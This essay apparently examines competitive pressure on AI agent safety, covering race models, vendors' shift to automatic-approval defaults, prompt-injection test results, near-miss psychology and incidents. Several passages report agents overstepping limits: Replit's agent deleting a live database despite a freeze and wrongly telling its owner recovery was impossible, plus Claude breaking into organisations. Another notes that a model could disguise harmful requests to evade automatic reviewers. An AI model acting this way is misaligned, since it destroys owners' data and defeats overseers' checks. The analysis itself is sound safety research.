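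Boldness adds only 1 to a firm's profit, so a firm that does 2 units of harm will choose caution if it expects to pay for more than half of it. If victims can prove who harmed them in 40% of cases, the average bill is 0.8 and both firms stay bold. At 60%, the bill is 1.2 and both become cautious, so a modest improvement in tracing harm could change how a whole industry behaves.

### Racing for a single prize

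*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

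A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but a disaster also becomes more likely if it would have won anyway. These effects balance at

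s = µ / (en)

or at full safety if µ is at least en. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, which means that the largest possible gap in capability counts as much as the difference between full precautions and none.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
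| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In these examples, more teams and more enmity both increase the danger. The race is also more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing about them. A team that knows it is weak has to gamble to win, and a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

Every team in this model bears the full harm of a disaster, and most still take risks. Bearing the harm was enough to make firms careful in the two-firm game, but here losing the race can be almost as bad as a disaster. If teams did not mind losing, the formula would give full safety for any number of teams.

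Most businesses that use AI agents are closer to the two-firm game, since a web designer who loses one order can win the next. The race model fits AI developers better, if they believe that whoever finishes first will dominate. But the model leaves out customers and regulators, who might stop a careless team before it wins.

### How earlier races ended

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, regard races to cut safety as an old problem with known remedies. Their examples are fire safety in American garment factories, food and worker safety in meatpacking, and the steamboat, mining and early aviation industries. Companies could skimp on safety because the harm fell on other people and because customers and workers found it hard to tell a safe business from a dangerous one.

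According to Narayanan and Kapoor, each race ended once regulation made companies bear these costs. Regulators can inspect a company's methods, make it liable for harm, or require labels that let buyers compare products. The essay does not cover how long reform took, but its dates for meatpacking span the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Also, unlike a factory, an anonymous owner's agent has no address for an inspector to visit.

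The essay's main modern example is self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Waymo as careful and open about safety, Cruise and Tesla as more aggressive, and Uber's self-driving unit as notoriously lax. By April 2025, Waymo led on safety, Cruise was about to close, Uber had sold its unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these results, because Cruise fell behind Waymo largely after losing its licence. They credit regulators with a small but useful role, mainly through the threat of revoking a licence.

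Four companies are a small sample, and they differed in money and experience as well as caution. Tesla's later history is also less clear-cut. In June 2025 it began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in self-driving cars, each monitored by an employee on board. That August a federal jury in Miami ordered it to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. A verdict that large should encourage caution, but a company of Tesla's size can pay it and carry on.

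The opposite happened in social media, where TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor think that neither the market nor regulators did enough about the possible harm, partly because the harm is hard to trace. A car crash can be tied to a time, a place and a manufacturer, but researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms affect people. Transport also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety in the early decades of the car.

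Competition is more likely to restrain boldness that hurts customers than boldness that hurts strangers. If an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the customer will know whom to blame, but a stranger may never notice that an agent has taken a password from their computer. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice the break-in.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect less of a race between countries, because accidents mostly hurt the country that regulated badly. They compare AI to nuclear power, which provoked a strong public backlash in many countries and never had an arms race like the one for nuclear weapons. The comparison fits a badly run hospital system better than an agent on the internet, which can harm people abroad as easily as those at home.

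### Coding agents that stop asking

Coding agents are a good current test because several companies sell similar products to the same programmers and change them often. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the company's automatic reviewer as an optional preview earlier in 2026. Anthropic still called asking for approval "a safe default." It described auto mode as a middle path for people who would otherwise skip the checks, and recommended using it in isolated environments.

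OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to Codex in April. In May, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company stopped offering new users a mode called Ask Every Time. They could get the same behaviour only by choosing a list of permitted actions and leaving it empty. A week later Cursor made automatic review its recommended default.

Anthropic followed on 14 August, making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. Large companies had to opt in at first, but Anthropic's documentation for later versions lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan. In late October Anthropic began making it the default in most Claude apps for individuals and teams, so the change now affects people who don't write software.

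Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a more cautious default for Copilot in VS Code, its code editor. Sessions start with manual approval, except that an agent working in a separate copy of a project always runs without asking. In June Techzine reported that VS Code had enabled Autopilot, which approves its own actions, by default. Since sessions still start with manual approval, this probably meant that Microsoft had made the option available to everyone.

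| Product | How a new session starts | Option with an automatic reviewer | Option with no reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode | Auto mode | Bypass mode |
| Cursor | Auto-review, the recommended default | Auto-review | Run Everything |
| Codex | Works freely within the project, asks before going online or outside it | Auto-review | Full Access |
| Copilot in VS Code | Manual permissions | Assisted permissions | Allow all |

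Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists three similar modes for the data company's coding agent. Vendors have therefore converged on much the same options but disagree about the default. Every product in the table lets a determined user turn off review.

### Whether bold users moved the default

The vendors' own explanations suggest that bold users, who disliked being asked for approval, did much to change the products for everyone. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent approval requests drive people to Full Access, or to rules so broad that the agent can run almost anything. Anthropic found that the share of users with a rule allowing some shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

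At least one careful user complained about a pre-ticked box on an approval request, in the Cursor forum thread *Run mode not respected*. Approving that one command with the box ticked switched all of the user's future sessions to automatic review. Cursor's representative conceded that the consent was not clear enough.

Vendors may instead have replaced reckless bypassing with something safer. Auto mode suspends a user's broadest rules, so the classifier now checks each Python program that an agent could previously have run unchecked. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic says auto mode stopped an agent at the company from shutting down hundreds of processors training models. Anthropic also strengthened auto mode after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, reducing the share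 of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

In OpenAI's example, automatic review cut the number of approval requests reaching the user from 720 to three. Of 10,000 actions by Codex, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer method for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

Each reading is right about some users. Auto mode adds a reviewer for someone who had been using bypass mode, but someone who carefully read every request no longer makes those decisions personally. A new default affects the boldest users least, because they have already chosen their own setting. Anthropic left such choices in place and asked some users once whether they wanted to switch. It did not say in its announcement how many people in bypass mode agreed.

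For everyone else, the change probably reduced the danger of each action. The classifier let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as Anthropic's paid testers did, so an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for more of them to get through. Anthropic reports that, among team and enterprise customers, people using auto mode submitted only about 25% more code changes. The comparison is rough, because code changes don't measure attempted dangerous commands, and people who choose auto mode may already have been more productive.

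But the norm for how long an agent may work alone has loosened. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. Those pauses were one restraint that did not depend on the user's vigilance. Trębacz and colleagues add that an automatic reviewer is not guaranteed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since the model could make a harmful request look harmless.

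Bold users gave vendors a reason to stop asking for approval, but vendors chose the replacement. They could have offered only the old approval requests and a bypass mode, but several also built a reviewer. Most of the evidence that these reviewers work comes from the companies that sell them.

### Whether buyers can reward safety

Vendors also compete on safety when they think customers will notice. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex in prompt injection tests. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without an automatic reviewer, the rates were 0.09% for Claude and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model mattered more than the reviewer. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change the result.

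Such comparisons could reward careful vendors, but buyers rarely have them. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of public safety information, such as test results, known incidents and protections against harmful actions, on each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Of the 240 entries, 135 were empty. For 25 agents they found no results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found nothing about testing by outsiders.

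Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on risks and testing) that covered the agent itself as well as the underlying model. This matters because an agent's tools and memory can create dangers that the model alone does not have. Nine agents had published capability scores. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot each had information in one.

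Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the agents themselves, so an empty entry does not prove that a developer skipped a test. Business products had the most gaps, with 66% of their entries empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. A large customer may get the missing results privately before signing a contract, but a small firm or hobbyist usually cannot and has to choose a product without them.

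The Index also grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents are at levels 1 and 2 while staff design them, but often run at levels 3 to 5 afterwards. An incoming email can then trigger one without anyone approving that task.

Institutions may still be delegating cautiously, because Staufer and colleagues graded the most capable version that customers could easily set up, and customers may choose a more restricted one. HubSpot's agents, for example, require approval by default, although a business can let them run automatically. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page says that autonomy is rising as companies release more agents, but the evidence for a trend is limited because the previous Index used different criteria to choose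 its agents.

### When a bold minority changes careful firms

The two-firm game suggests that a few bold competitors need not change anyone's best choice. A bold rival makes a cautious firm poorer, but the firm still gains 1 by becoming bold, as it would have anyway. The rival's example matters more if the firm could go out of business. Suppose there are many firms and a share b of them are bold, so that a cautious firm earns

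3 − 2b

A firm that needs 2 to survive can stay cautious until half of its competitors are bold, but one that needs 2.8 can do so only until one in ten is. A small bold minority can therefore push firms with thin profit margins to become bold too, while a bank with loyal customers can wait longer. Hobbyists do not count towards b, because they do not compete for the bank's customers.

They can still affect the bank if both use the same software. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals, it gave administrators at large companies more time to review the change, then made it the default there too. Administrators who prefer the old default have to notice the change and reverse it. Sessions still start in manual mode at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, so legal duties can preserve a stricter default after the rest of the market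 has adopted a looser one.

Boldness can also come from inside a careful company, as it did from Gusto's engineers.

### Firms that tightened their limits

OpenAI loosened one kind of limit for its own staff and tightened another. Auto-review handles most of their use of Codex's desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed. But OpenAI (2026) reports that staff must run Codex in a sandbox and so cannot use Full Access. Codex can reach approved websites but needs permission for unfamiliar ones, and employees cannot override these rules. These limits are close to the restricted access Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

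Other vendors have given companies ways to do the same. In spring 2026, Microsoft's GitHub announced Bypass Approvals and Autopilot modes for Copilot in Visual Studio Code (GitHub, 2026). By June, administrators could stop staff from skipping approval requests, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). Microsoft disables the Claude and Codex agents in VS Code wherever Copilot's managed settings apply, so a company that uses those settings to tighten control of Copilot also shuts out these competitors.

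In October Cursor added a setting that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the current project, and let administrators impose it on everyone. The default still allows the agent to read those files. Anthropic made a stricter change to Claude Code runs that a program starts without a person present. Some of these used to start in auto mode, but recent versions start them in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval if nobody has arranged a way to give it.

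The vendors have not published figures on how many companies use these controls, so apart from OpenAI's account of its own staff, this evidence mostly shows that the controls are available to firms, not that firms use them. The controls also depend on the administrator being more cautious than the user. On a home computer, the same person usually has both roles and can turn off any controls the vendor enabled by default.

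## Whether public failures make users more careful

An owner who has loosened the limits on an agent at home is usually the only person who can tighten them again. News of a failure might act as a deterrent, making the risk seem larger and persuading the owner to restore stricter limits. Someone who reads that an agent deleted a company's records may stop their own agent from reaching anything they can't replace. Vendors may also respond by changing a default setting, and legislators by writing a law.

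But agents' risky actions usually don't end badly, and repeated luck can make users less careful. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but those flights returned safely, and managers came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Willison (2025) summarises the idea by saying that organisations that get away with relaxing their standards build the unsafe attitude into their culture. He was recommending Johann Rehberger's essay applying the idea to AI, and wondered if anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused a headline-grabbing loss.

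In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison describes the same drift in his own work. He has started to treat coding agents like another team's software, which he doesn't inspect until he has to. Claude Code has no reputation to lose, as another team would, but it keeps producing good code. He worries that each unchecked success makes him more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

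A third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues also said they had become less careful over time. This may be reasonable, since an owner who has watched an agent succeed for months has some reason to trust it more. But it is a mistake to count cases where only luck prevented harm as successes.

### When luck looks like skill

Suppose an owner thinks an agent issues a destructive command in either 1% or 10% of its tasks, and considers the two rates equally likely. On the next task, the agent deletes a folder, but the owner has a backup and loses nothing. An agent with the 10% rate is ten times as likely to do this, so the owner should now be 91% sure that the rate is 10%. If the owner instead records the task as a success because no files were lost, that probability falls from 50% to 48%.

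In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people respond to near misses. In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about equally after a success and a near miss, and gave a significantly different rating only after a failure.

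In a second set of studies, participants chose between safer and riskier courses of action. In one experiment, described in Dillon and Tinsley's supplementary material, everyone received the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Knowing about near misses led people to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, though they did not necessarily think a failure was less likely. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people feel risk through association but work out probabilities by following rules.

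If that is right, publishing failure rates may do little to make owners more careful once they have taken a risk and avoided harm. The first study also suggests that companies may praise an employee who gives an agent too much access, because it saved time and nothing broke. But the studies tested judgements about other people's projects and simulated risks. An owner whose own savings are at stake may take a near miss more seriously.

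The effect also depends on how people interpret what happened. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, and ask when it leads to complacency and when it leads to action, with examples including hurricanes and an oil rig threatened by a storm. According to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and take more risk. So an owner who thinks "the backup worked" may take more risk afterwards than one who thinks "I nearly lost everything".

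Organisations can encourage the second interpretation, but a hobbyist has no manager to do so. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports research by Peter Madsen, who found that NASA recorded near misses better, and used them more to improve its operations, when its leaders stressed safety and a project's importance.

### What rocket makers learned from failed launches

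Outright failure may teach more than a near miss. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Vinit Desai, 2010) studied organisations that launch rockets, whose failures are frequent and hard to hide. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, and estimated how each organisation's record affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After one year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure and 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, about 70% of the lesson from a failure would remain after three years, and about 4% of the lesson from a success.

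In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. In early 2003 foam damage destroyed the shuttle Columbia and killed its crew of seven. NASA suspended shuttle flights, and investigators conducted over 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. Desai attributes the different responses to NASA considering the first flight a success and the second a failure (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

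The statistical result is weaker than it looks. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that the usual method, which Madsen and Desai used in some form, can detect learning where none exists. When launches are grouped by how many failures the organisation has already had, a run of successes within a group almost always ends in a failure, because that failure moves the organisation into the next group. The method therefore makes failure look more likely as successes accumulate and less likely as failures accumulate, even if chance alone decides every launch. It produced strong evidence of learning even when applied to random records with a constant 1% chance of failure.

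The same paper examined over 111,000 American liver transplants. The usual method appeared to show that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but it found an effect about twice as large in random data designed to match the real data. A better test compared each operation with the one before it at the same transplant centre. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher, against a normal risk of about 1.18%. This is the opposite of learning, although the estimate is imprecise. The paper does not claim to refute Madsen and Desai, whose analysis may have avoided some of these problems.

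Even real lessons can fade. According to The Space Review, special teams responded to one launch failure by inspecting the wiring of existing boosters and developing tools and procedures to prevent damage, but the same thing happened again 12 years later. At Madsen and Desai's retention rate, only about a quarter of a lesson would remain after 12 years.

Like a launch company, an AI vendor has staff who can investigate a failure. They can also compare it with other customers' reports and change the product. A hobbyist whose agent deletes their photographs is unlikely to write a report, and may just restore what they can and start the agent again.

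### After Replit's agent deleted a database

Replit sells an online service in which an AI agent builds software from plain-English instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a small media and events company for the software industry, was using it to build an application. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database of 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* says Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

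This public failure was partly a near miss, because the loss was smaller than it first seemed. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually after the agent told him he could not. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the data was real but the application was a demo, and that he lost about 100 hours of work.

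Besides apologizing, Replit changed its product. Its applications had used one database for both testing and live customer data, so an agent testing changes could destroy data that customers relied on. Within three days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for the two purposes, a better system for restoring earlier versions, and a mode for planning without changing anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separate databases became the default for new applications, initially as a test release.

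Replit's *Production databases* documentation from May 2026 still describes a separate live database, which opens in read-only mode in the company's database tool. The change has therefore lasted, and it protects even customers who never heard of Lemkin and would not have read a warning.

The planning mode depends more on the user. In an announcement collected by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit says that Plan Mode lets people discuss a project with the agent without changing its code, and that the normal mode is now called Build mode. Cautious users can now choose to plan first, but the agent still builds by default. SaaStr also wrote that the new mode would not truly enforce a freeze on changes, the instruction Lemkin's agent had ignored.

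Lemkin went on to delegate more. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that he was still using Replit days after the deletion, citing "mega improvements". SaaStr's *The Day AI Agents Stopped Being Tools and Became My Team* claims that after 125 days of building with agents, he had over ten applications in public use, which had been used more than 750,000 times in total. SaaStr's *A Deep Dive with the Replit Team on Our Agents* reports that by 2026 the company had three people and at least 21 agents. One of the agents, built on Replit, sends marketing campaigns on its own.

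Lemkin may still have learned from the failure. After the deletion, SaaStr recommended that companies start agents with minimal permissions and extend them only as the agents prove reliable. It now advises people to review everything an agent produces for 30 days before it goes out. This resembles the staged trial Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If Replit had become safer, it was also reasonable to trust it with more. But the figures are SaaStr's own, from articles that promote its use of AI, and Replit's executives took part in SaaStr's 2026 conference. The figures show that a well-publicised failure did not stop one bold delegator from expanding what agents do, but they don't show whether each agent now has more or less access than the one that deleted the database.

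Replit's fix also protects only Replit users. A year after the deletion, Willison quoted a note about an investigation into a handful of reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. People who give an agent access to files on a home computer still have to set up a sandbox or a backup themselves.

### An inbox and two laboratories

The OpenClaw agent that deleted Summer Yue's email in February 2026 is a better test of how hobbyists respond, because people who run OpenClaw agents set most of their own limits. Yue's public account gave them a specific reason not to rely too much on a small trial. But an owner who learned only that the word "stop" would have halted the agent would interrupt their own agent sooner but still give it as much access.

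Anthropic's decision in April to keep OpenClaw off its flat-rate subscriptions made always-on agents more expensive. But the company was mainly concerned about computing power, so the decision doesn't count as deterrence just because it followed a mishap.

The laboratories changed their conduct more clearly. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own test records. The laboratories also paused some of their training and testing in August and September 2026, after these incidents. A company that pauses loses time against its competitors, so a pause is stronger evidence of deterrence than a statement of concern.

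OpenAI's earlier behaviour looks more like what the near-miss studies found. Some of its staff had noticed warning signs weeks before, but the company responded thoroughly only after another company had suffered an obvious break-in. The delay may have had other causes, such as poor communication between teams, so the sequence is consistent with normalisation but doesn't prove it.

A pause in training or testing also leaves existing customers' permissions unchanged. That same August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. A laboratory can thus become more careful with its own experiments while its customers' agents work with fewer interruptions, although auto mode may well be safer than the permission prompts it replaced.

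Lawmakers have so far mostly proposed limits rather than enacted them. Senator Warner's office summarised his bill on AI agents in June, so OpenAI's disclosure in July cannot have prompted it. Neither his bill nor the later one from Senators Hawley and Murphy will restrain an owner unless it becomes law and is enforced.

### Why the lesson may miss the boldest owners

Many owners of agents started using them after the last public failure. Active users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so even if nobody stopped using it, at most one in five of those active at the end of June had been active when the year began. Newcomers may have read about earlier accidents, but they have not had to repair the damage. A vendor can build what it learned from a failure into its product, as Replit did, but each new owner of a home-made agent starts with whatever settings they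 happen to copy.

Owners can also decide that a failure does not apply to them. Yue blamed the way OpenClaw shortened a long conversation, and Replit's problem was a shared database. Someone with a small inbox and no database may reasonably conclude that neither accident could happen to them. The general lesson, that an agent should not have access to anything its owner can't bear to lose, is easier to ignore than a specific fault.

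An agent's owner may learn nothing from its failure if someone else bears the loss. The gym member who lost a reservation to Andrew Bird's agent had good reason to want tighter limits on the agent but no control over it. Bird lost nothing except perhaps some embarrassment. A failure that nobody detects looks like a success to the owner and adds to the record on which they base their trust. Some of Anthropic's break-ins went undetected until the company reviewed its records.

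Some mishaps benefit the person responsible. The gym story brought attention to an AI company. Lemkin, who advises companies on how to use software for a living, got material for articles and conference talks from a deleted database. People who want such benefits may see a public failure as a reason to experiment more, though nobody knows how many owners are like this.

Every owner who adds a limit after a public failure protects at least themselves, but nearly all owners must become more careful to prevent an accident that any one of them can cause. Suppose 10,000 owners give agents dangerous access, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident that affects everyone. At least one accident is almost certain. If a public failure persuades 90% of them to withdraw that access, the remaining 1,000 still have a 63% chance of causing at least one accident. If those who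 remain are the least careful, their individual risk is probably above 0.1%.

### Comparing permissions before and after an incident

To find out whether failures deter people, a researcher would need to know what owners allowed their agents to do before and after a well-known incident. A simple comparison could mislead, because permissions were already changing for other reasons. It would help to compare users of the affected product with users of a similar one. Suppose the share with broad permissions changed like this:

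| | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product with the mishap | 40% | 34% | −6 points |
| Similar product | 40% | 43% | +3 points |

If both products would otherwise have followed the same trend, the mishap reduced the share by nine percentage points. The true effect might be larger, because users of the second product could have read the news too.

The average would still not show whether the boldest users had become more careful. Suppose half of the first product's users are cautious and half are bold. If the share with broad permissions fell from 20% to 8% among the cautious and stayed at 60% among the bold, the overall share would fall from 40% to 34%, as in the table. The researcher would therefore have to sort users by the permissions they had before the incident and follow the same people afterwards. It would also help to separate company accounts from personal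 ones and to check whether any tightening lasted more than a few weeks.

None of the usage studies by Anthropic, UpGuard or Salerno and colleagues makes this comparison. Anthropic's figures show that rules letting some shell commands run without a prompt were becoming more common in Claude Code. By June 2026, months after the stories about Yue's inbox and the attack on Shambaugh, about half of its command-line users had such a rule. The stories did not reverse the trend, but the rules might have spread faster without them, and most Claude Code users may never have heard of either case.

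Vendors already have much of the necessary data, since they can see which mode a session starts in and whether the same account later changes it. Outsiders could run a smaller study using settings files like those UpGuard collected. Public code repositories normally keep a dated history of every file, so a researcher could check which permissions developers added or removed in the weeks around an incident. This would miss most hobbyists, who have no reason to publish the settings of an agent that runs on their own computer.
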